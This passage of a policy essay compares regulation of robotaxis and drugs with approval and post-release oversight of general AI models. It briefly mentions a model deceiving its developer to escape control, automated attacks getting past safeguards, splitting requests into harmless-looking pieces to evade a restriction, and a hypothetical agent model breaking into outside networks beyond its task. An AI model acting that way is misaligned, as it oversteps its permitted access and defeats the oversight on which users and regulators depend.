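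*The Enemy of Good* doesn't help much with deciding when a vehicle has become 10% safer than the average human driver. An 80% chance of demonstrating a 10% lower death rate would take about 51 billion miles, by the method Kalra and Paddock used a year earlier. Waymo drives about 200 million miles a year, so that would take it about 255 years. Demonstrating a 10% lower injury rate would take about 720 million miles, or three and a half years. An authority that adopted the policy would have to rely on injuries, near misses and the company's safety case, and could easily approve a system that was 10% worse.

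Comparing automated vehicles with the average driver can also mislead, because that average includes drunk drivers and teenagers. A vehicle that is 10% safer than average could increase deaths if it mostly replaces careful drivers. A robotaxi that takes people home from bars at midnight might save lives even if it drives no better than average.

### The drug lag

Economists argued about this for medicines long before they did for cars. Congress tightened the drug laws in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Under the 1938 law, a company had to submit evidence that a drug was safe and could start selling it after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. The 1962 law required the company to prove that the drug also worked and to get the agency's approval before selling it.

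The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the result in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used data from before 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market, then projected how many would have appeared without the law. The projection stayed close to the earlier average of about 41 a year, but the actual number fell to about 16. Peltzman attributed the difference to the law. He also found little sign that the share of ineffective drugs had fallen. He concluded that the law cost patients as much as a 5% to 10% tax on all their drug purchases.

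In the same period, the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain and found that new drugs often reached British patients first, a difference he called a "drug lag". The phrase caught on partly because it drew attention to victims who would otherwise go unnoticed. A regulator who approves a dangerous drug will eventually face the people it injured, but no one can name the patients who would have lived if a good drug had arrived two years earlier. Officials may therefore be too cautious, and the same could be true of those who approve robotaxis.

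Critics first objected that Peltzman's projection attributed the whole decline to the law, although the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962 and fell in other countries as well. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) made a fairer comparison, finding that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If Britain shows what would have happened anyway, American rules roughly halved the productivity of research, which is still a large effect but much smaller than the total decline. But Britain had also tightened its own checks after thalidomide, so its decline may partly reflect regulation too.

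Other critics pointed out that counting new drugs gives a minor variation on an existing pill the same weight as a cure. If the law mainly discouraged minor variations, patients lost less than the count suggests. Peltzman also judged how well drugs worked partly by how much people kept buying them, which is a poor guide when neither patients nor doctors can easily tell whether a drug helped. Similarly, passengers can't judge a robotaxi's risk of a fatal crash from a few hundred smooth rides.

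### Failures cause delay too

Supporters of review can also use the drug example. Congress passed the 1962 law because of the thalidomide disaster, so if Peltzman is right about the losses the law caused, they are partly due to that disaster. A company that launches too early can likewise bring stricter rules on everyone else.

Robotaxis have already had smaller setbacks of this kind. Cruise's service never recovered from its 2023 crash. After Baidu's cars stalled in Wuhan, China stopped all robotaxi companies from expanding, including those whose cars had kept running. Waymo paused freeway driving in May 2026, and its Californian rides fell from a peak of about 330,000 a week in April to about 288,000 a week in July and August. Hubbard noted the overlap, though the figures can't prove that the pause caused the drop.

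These losses should be counted, but they justify only a limited delay. If launching now carries a 10% chance of a failure that stops all service for two years, the average loss is 2.4 months of driving. A review that took longer than that would lose more driving than it saved, even if it removed the whole risk. The Dutch authority spent more than 18 months on Tesla's system, so a review of that length would need other benefits to justify it.

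The setbacks have also been shorter and narrower than the warnings about public trust suggest. Cruise's failure put it out of business, but Waymo then built a fleet of more than 2,000 cars in California under the same regulators. Waymo's rides in the state reached a record in September 2026, less than two months after the company began restoring freeway service, and were up 50% from a year before.

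## Whether the evidence applies to general AI systems

Companies that build general AI systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots, must also decide when a product is ready to launch. Most rules for these systems are less than two years old, so lawmakers have little direct experience with them. Automated driving has a longer record, which includes AI software released to the public both with and without outside approval. How much of that record applies to language models depends on whether they resemble robotaxis in the ways that make safety checks effective.

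### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models separately from particular uses of AI. Anyone who offers such a model in the EU must document how they built it and give companies that build on it the information they need. If training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the Act presumes that the model could cause harm on a large scale. The developer must then test it, including by attacking its safeguards, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October.

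No authority has to approve the model. The developer runs the tests and judges the results, which is closer to how the United States regulates cars than to European type approval. The Commission can later demand documents, run its own evaluations, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

The Act has stricter rules for uses it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists sorting job applications, scoring exams and assisting in surgery as examples. The supplier must complete a conformity assessment before sale, and for most high-risk uses it carries out the assessment itself. Legislators postponed these rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The two bodies writing the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one, on quality management, by October 2026. The rules now take effect on 2 December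 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The AI Act leaves vehicles to the type approval laws and requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. A robotaxi's driving software therefore needs a certificate from an authority in the EU, while a language model that talks to the passengers does not.

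American states rely mainly on AI developers publishing safety information. In 2023 OpenAI wanted governments to license powerful models, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a later consensus forming around published safety frameworks, in which developers explain how they assess and reduce risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills had moved from liability towards transparency, partly because of controversy over an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047.

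California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish such a framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require such reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027. It will require annual independent audits from 2028, which no other state does, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

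The definition of an incident matters as much as the reporting deadline. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and New York laws generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, though they also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape control. Under such a harm requirement, Waymo would not have had to report that its cars had entered closed freeway lanes, because they hurt nobody.

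Federal policy changed quickly in 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence. On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary safety accord. Each company is supposed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor its models, by 31 December. But Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports no penalty for missing the date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

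Three proposals in Congress would go further. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

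None of the three would override stronger state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft from September would have done so. The Foundation for American Innovation explained that the July version of FRONTIER would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures.

| Measure | Status | Before release | After release |
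|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Documents, tests and risk reduction by the developer | Incident reports; Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | December 2027 and August 2028 | Conformity assessment, usually by the supplier | Monitoring and incident reports |
| California SB 53 | In force | Published safety framework | Incident reports within 15 days |
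| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Published safety framework | Incident reports; annual audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal team and outside auditor | Same team and auditor |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Independent evaluation and government approval | Approval is the main control |
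| SAFE AI Act | Draft | Government tests and binding standards | Emergency orders to halt; liability |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Independent evaluation; power to block | Incident reports |

Most of the duties that developers must already meet before release set no standard that a model could fail. A developer can publish a framework, run the tests it describes and launch the model without having to persuade anyone outside the company. Hashim and colleagues nevertheless say that MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If they are right, the United States is moving towards requiring approval before AI models are released, while the EU relies on developers to check their own models, which is roughly the reverse of how the two regulate cars.

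### The case for approval before release

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has studied the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for decades. His paper *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to experiment on a product and then uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. Companies run more experiments under this system because the regulator demands stronger evidence than they would. Drug companies also behave well in front of the FDA because most of their future profit depends on products that the agency has yet to approve. That incentive might be even stronger for AI developers, who replace their main models every few months.

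For this to work, the regulator has to know what the product is, who is responsible for it, and when someone is developing a new one. It must be able to see the experiments and their results. It must also be able to count the harms and estimate how likely they are. Car crashes meet this last condition, and so does liver damage from a drug, because doctors can detect it with a blood test and add up cases across thousands of patients.

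General AI meets some of these conditions. A few large companies build the most capable models, and training takes so much computing power that a regulator might notice an undeclared project. But customers can cheaply alter a model by training a small add-on, and the regulator would have to decide which altered versions need a new review. Carpenter considers the harms a more serious problem, since nobody has a reliable list of what could go wrong or knows how likely each harm is.

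One answer is to stress-test AI models, as regulators do with banks, to see how they fail. Carpenter knows of no financial regulator that requires such a test before a company releases a product, so someone would have to decide what result counts as a pass. He also proposes "speculative pathology", in which people and AI models imagine unprecedented harms so that regulators don't assume the worst case has already happened.

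Carpenter leaves open the possibility that approval could work for general AI systems. US federal drug law began in 1906 by letting the government act against drugs already on sale. Approval came later, as scientists learned to measure poisoning and run trials. Governments could likewise start by registering AI models and collecting incident reports, then design tests for the dangers they find. Strict countries would not necessarily have to loosen their rules to compete. European drug regulation was once less demanding than American regulation, but it moved towards the American standard.

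The strongest argument for acting before release comes from the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which argues that a regulator's power and a company's reasons to comply both peak before the product goes on sale. Carpenter cites figures that support this. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies. AI Now adds that large technology companies can treat fines as a business expense but cannot pay to get around a refusal to let them sell.

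AI Now also values approval because it produces knowledge about products. Drug companies had little reason to find out how their products worked until they needed evidence to sell them. But AI Now thinks approval best suits finished applications. An examiner can ask whether a medical chatbot gives sound advice and which patients it might hurt, but may find it impossible to list in advance every harm the underlying model could cause.

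*Safe before sale* (2023), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, recommends making approval of the underlying model the main checkpoint, because a fault in one model can spread to every product built on it. High-risk uses would need a second approval. Developers would have to prove that a model is safe, instead of the regulator having to prove that it is dangerous. The report accepts that compliance costs could favour large companies and that regulators would depend on the industry for expertise. Tesla's dealings with RDW show how a company can use that dependence to press for a lighter review.

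Approval also needs enough examiners. In comments on a proposed federal system, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement to test before release is only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Because there are only about five leading developers, the government might test their systems faster and more independently than private assessors would. Supporters of FRONTIER prefer private assessors. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom calls for competing verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". Competition could improve verifiers' methods, but if developers choose and pay them, it could also reward the least demanding one.

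### The case for learning after release

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, thinks lawsuits can help while regulators are still working out what to regulate. Her example in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024) is fracking, in which companies pump fluid into rock to release gas. At first nobody knew enough about the danger to groundwater to write good rules. People who believed fracking had harmed them could sue, and their cases could bring out evidence that regulators then used.

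Even the FDA learns a great deal about a drug after approving it, because far more people take the drug than took part in its trials. If the maker discovers a new risk, it should return to the agency with the evidence, and if it doesn't, patients should be able to sue. Sharkey calls this "information-forcing", because the threat of a lawsuit gives the maker a reason to look for risks and disclose them.

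Approval can also work poorly for products that keep changing. The FDA at first approved medical AI only if the algorithm stayed the same in use. It has since begun to rely more on monitoring, because requiring a new application for every change would not suit a learning system. Vehicle authorities face the same difficulty with driving software.

Sharkey argues that a court can ask who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, even if nobody can explain why a model produced a particular output. That is probably the developer if a chatbot recommends a fatal dose of a common medicine, or the hospital if it connected the chatbot to the wrong patient's records.

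Approval can hinder this learning. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the US Supreme Court held that full FDA approval of a medical device blocks most product liability claims under state law. According to The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability*, Sharkey would let a case proceed if it raised a risk that the agency had not considered. A federal licence for AI models would need a similar rule, or it could protect developers from the lawsuits most likely to reveal what the examiners had missed.

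Lawsuits are a slow way to learn, however. Someone has to be hurt, realise that a model was responsible and find a lawyer, and by the time a court hears the case the developer may have replaced the model several times. A settlement can also keep the evidence secret. Sharkey herself warns against leaving the field to private companies for too long. While the FDA hesitated over home genetic tests, 23andMe built a large private genetic database, which gave it an advantage over later competitors.

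### Cummings's lessons from cars

Missy Cummings, an engineer who advised NHTSA from 2021, drew five lessons for AI in her IEEE Spectrum article *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She argues that automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer, that AI fails in ways that are hard to predict, and that statistical guesses cannot replace judgement when information is missing. She adds that models need constant maintenance and that their effects on the systems around them matter as much as their individual mistakes.

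The lesson about surrounding systems has held up best. Cummings described 20 Cruise cars that lost their connection and jammed a street, about three years before Baidu's outage in Wuhan. Similarly, if thousands of companies relied on one language model, their software could all stop working or make the same mistake at the same time, and testing a single conversation would not reveal that risk.

Her lesson that AI systems need maintenance is also persuasive. A Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus because the car's software had estimated where the rear was from the length of a normal bus. A language model can similarly give outdated advice after a law or a medical guideline changes.

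Later evidence gives less support to the lesson about judgement. Cummings wrote that self-driving cars had about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers, but Waymo later had fewer rear-end injury crashes than its human benchmark. Its software may lack some kinds of understanding, but it has still driven more safely than people in the places where it operates.

Cummings wants regulators to set operating boundaries for AI, issue permits and hire people who understand the technology. Boundaries have worked well for cars, because California could ban Waymo from freeways without removing it from other streets. The right boundaries are less obvious for a product that writes poems, software and medical advice.

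### Testing the comparison feature by feature

| Feature | Robotaxi | General AI model | Effect on the case for checks before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of use | Set streets, speeds and weather | Almost any task | Weakens |
| Count of exposure | Miles | Conversations or tasks, which vary greatly in risk | Weakens |
| Human benchmark | Human crash rate | Available for only some tasks | Weakens |
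| Visible, traceable harm | Usually | Often neither | Strengthens |
| Ability to stop or update every copy | Yes | Yes if the developer hosts it; no if anyone can download it | Weakens if hosted; strengthens if downloadable |
| Containment within a jurisdiction | Mostly | Hardly at all | Strengthens, if several countries cooperate |
| Size of the worst case | Several deaths, or blocked streets | Possibly thousands of deaths | Strengthens |

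An examiner can drive the streets where a robotaxi will operate, but cannot try everything that people will ask of a language model, and users will invent tasks that the developer never considered. This weakens the case for a general certificate of safety. Examiners can still test for a few dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, without predicting every use. Deliberate attacks on a model also find some faults much faster than road testing finds faults in a car. Carpenter describes research in which one model attacked another and often got past its safeguards in fewer than 20 attempts.

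Attackers can also search for a general AI system's faults after launch. A robotaxi rarely meets someone looking for an arrangement of cones that will confuse it. But an attacker can find wording that defeats a language model's safeguards and post it online, and thousands of people can use it the same day. How often a fault appears in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it could do.

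Miles driven are an imperfect measure of exposure, but they are much more uniform than conversations with an AI model, which might be about dinner or nerve gas. Without a good unit, an authority cannot easily set a pass mark, such as a maximum number of harmful answers per million. Heavy use also makes faults appear quickly after release. If people hold 100 million conversations a day with a model, a fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations will appear about ten times a day, while a test of 100,000 conversations would have only about a 1% chance of finding it. Supporters of review can answer that perhaps nobody will recognise those ten cases as failures, and that a limited release would provide some of the same evidence while exposing fewer people.

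Researchers agree that robotaxis can be compared with human drivers, though they disagree about which crash rate to use. Similarly, a hospital could compare a model's diagnoses with those of its doctors. But there is no comparable human standard for a system that can advise millions of people at once or run thousands of copies of itself, so an examiner has no obvious threshold for approving it.

For some dangers, though, language models can be tested better than cars can. Researchers can randomly assign people to attempt a harmless task that resembles part of a cyberattack, with or without the model. If 10% succeed without it and 25% with it, a study with about 100 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Vehicle authorities can't run such an experiment on fatal crashes. The result would show how much the model adds to what people can already do, which is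 more useful for assessing the danger than whether it outperforms a human.

Harm from general AI systems is often harder to see and trace than harm from cars. A crash leaves a damaged car, a location and usually a witness. A person who loses money to a convincing email may never know that a model wrote it, and an investigator may be unable to tell which model did. Complaints, lawsuits and incident reports will miss much of this harm, and in Shavell's terms, developers are more likely than carmakers to escape suit. This makes it more important to catch problems before release. The best counterargument is that developers who host their models can search the records of what those models did, and a court can order them to hand the records over. Pre-release tests will also miss some hidden harms that develop slowly. If people gradually stop checking a model's answers, examiners will find that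 as hard to detect as drivers gradually ceasing to watch the road.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it for everyone within hours, while a carmaker has to wait for cars to download a repair. This makes early mistakes easier to correct and weakens the case for a long review. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that a House bill from July 2026 would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Such an order would work on models hosted by their developers.

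A recall would not work on an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the numbers that make it run. Anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and keep using the model after the developer withdraws it. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants hosting sites to take down harmful models, but that would not remove the copies people already have. A check before publication is the last that can cover every copy. Defenders of open models reply that outsiders can study them and find faults that a closed company might hide, and that a review in one country won't stop a developer in another from publishing. Those are good reasons to allow most open models, but they don't make a dangerous one easier to recall. The same problem arises if someone steals a hosted model.

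A robotaxi can only cause a crash where it operates, but an AI model released in one country can help someone attack a hospital in another. A country with strict rules may therefore suffer from a neighbour's lenient ones. This strengthens the case for checks before release but weakens any check that one country makes alone. Carpenter expects common international requirements to matter more for AI than for medicines, because developers may move to the cheapest jurisdiction. A large market still has some influence, since most companies want to sell there. For example, California's action against Waymo also kept its cars off freeways in other states. A large market lacks this influence over developers that give their models away, because they have no sales to lose.

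Weak containment also makes countries even worse comparison groups for AI models than they are for cars.

The failures that followed permission for automated driving killed one person, seriously injured another and blocked many roads. Carpenter's scenarios for AI are much worse, and include the loss of a power grid and the release of a biological weapon. No developer could pay for harm on that scale, so by Shavell's reasoning liability would give developers far too little reason to be careful. A recall or lawsuit would also come too late to undo the harm.

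One objection to reviewing AI models before release is that the probabilities of catastrophe are guesses, so a sufficiently terrible scenario could justify any delay. Carpenter warns that imagining the end of the world should not automatically lead to the most restrictive rule. A test may also miss the danger, while the delay certainly postpones any good the model would do. These objections support concentrating reviews on dangers that examiners know how to test for. They are weaker grounds for having no review, because a biological weapon does permanent harm to its victims, while a developer can recover from a three-month delay.

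Some features of general AI systems weaken the case for review, mostly by making it hard for examiners to judge a model as a whole. Others strengthen it because they could lead to harm that nobody can trace, undo or pay for. The driving record therefore gives little support for reviewing every new chatbot feature. A review limited to a few severe dangers, and to models whose weights the developer plans to publish, has a much better basis. But the driving record provides no direct evidence of how well such a review would work, because no automated vehicle could have caused a disaster on that scale.

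### Four tools applied to one language model

Four tools from automated driving need relatively little change to apply to general AI systems. A hypothetical developer wants to sell companies a language model that can operate a computer to find weaknesses in their own software. The developer hasn't yet discovered that once in every 200,000 tasks, the model follows a connection from the customer's network and breaks into somebody else's.

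**Staged release.** The developer first tests whether the model makes novices better at cyberattacks, then offers it to 500 security firms it has vetted. The firms give it a million tasks in the first month, and the model breaks into about five outside networks. If the developer had opened it to the public at once, and people had given it 20 million tasks a day, there would have been about 100 break-ins a day at the same rate.

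The small release can miss problems, as it can for robotaxis. A fault that occurs once in 20 million tasks would have only a 5% chance of appearing in the first month, but would appear about once a day after the public launch. Security firms are also unlikely to use the model for crime, so a good month with them is little evidence about misuse, just as safe driving in quiet suburbs is little evidence about safety in city centres. The developer should pay some testers to behave like criminals. If it plans to publish the weights, it should do so last, because no later order can undo publication.

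**Incident reports with a measure of use.** The developer reports the five break-ins, although nobody lost any data. It also reports the million tasks, which gives a rate of five per million. It then repairs the model and admits more customers. The next month there are 50 break-ins in 20 million tasks. The count has risen tenfold while the rate has halved to 2.5 per million, so an authority that received only the count would wrongly conclude that the model had become less safe.

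The authority also needs to know how thoroughly the developer searched its records. If it searched all of them in the first month and only a tenth in the second, the true number of break-ins in the second month may have been about 500, or 25 per million tasks, five times the original rate. Reports should give the share of records searched. They should also separate tasks that connect to outside computers from harmless ones such as explaining code. California asks robotaxi companies for miles as well as failures for much the same reason.

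The authority has the power to restrict one capability. After the second report, it orders the developer to stop the model from connecting to any network the customer has not proved it owns. Customers can still use the model to review code and write reports. This resembles California's freeway ban on Waymo.

It is harder to define the limits of an AI system's ability than those of a freeway, though. A user might get around the restriction by asking for the same attack in harmless-looking pieces. If outside testers try 1,000 times and never succeed, the rule of three puts the success rate for attempts like theirs below about 0.3%. A determined attacker will try something different, so the authority should repeat the tests with new methods before it lifts the order and after every major update.

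**Penalties for withholding evidence.** The developer could instead have hidden the break-ins. If the restriction costs it $5 million a day in lost sales, concealing the problem for 27 days saves $135 million. If the developer had a 20% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $675 million to make concealment unprofitable. New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million.

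Few legislatures would set a fine that high, but an authority can also refuse to let a dishonest company move to the next stage. Losing its permits hurt Cruise more than its fines did. The authority could also promise narrower restrictions to companies that report early, which would reduce what they gain by hiding a fault. Protecting employees who speak up, as California does, could raise the chance that a company is caught. If that chance rose from 20% to 50%, a penalty of just over $270 million would be enough.
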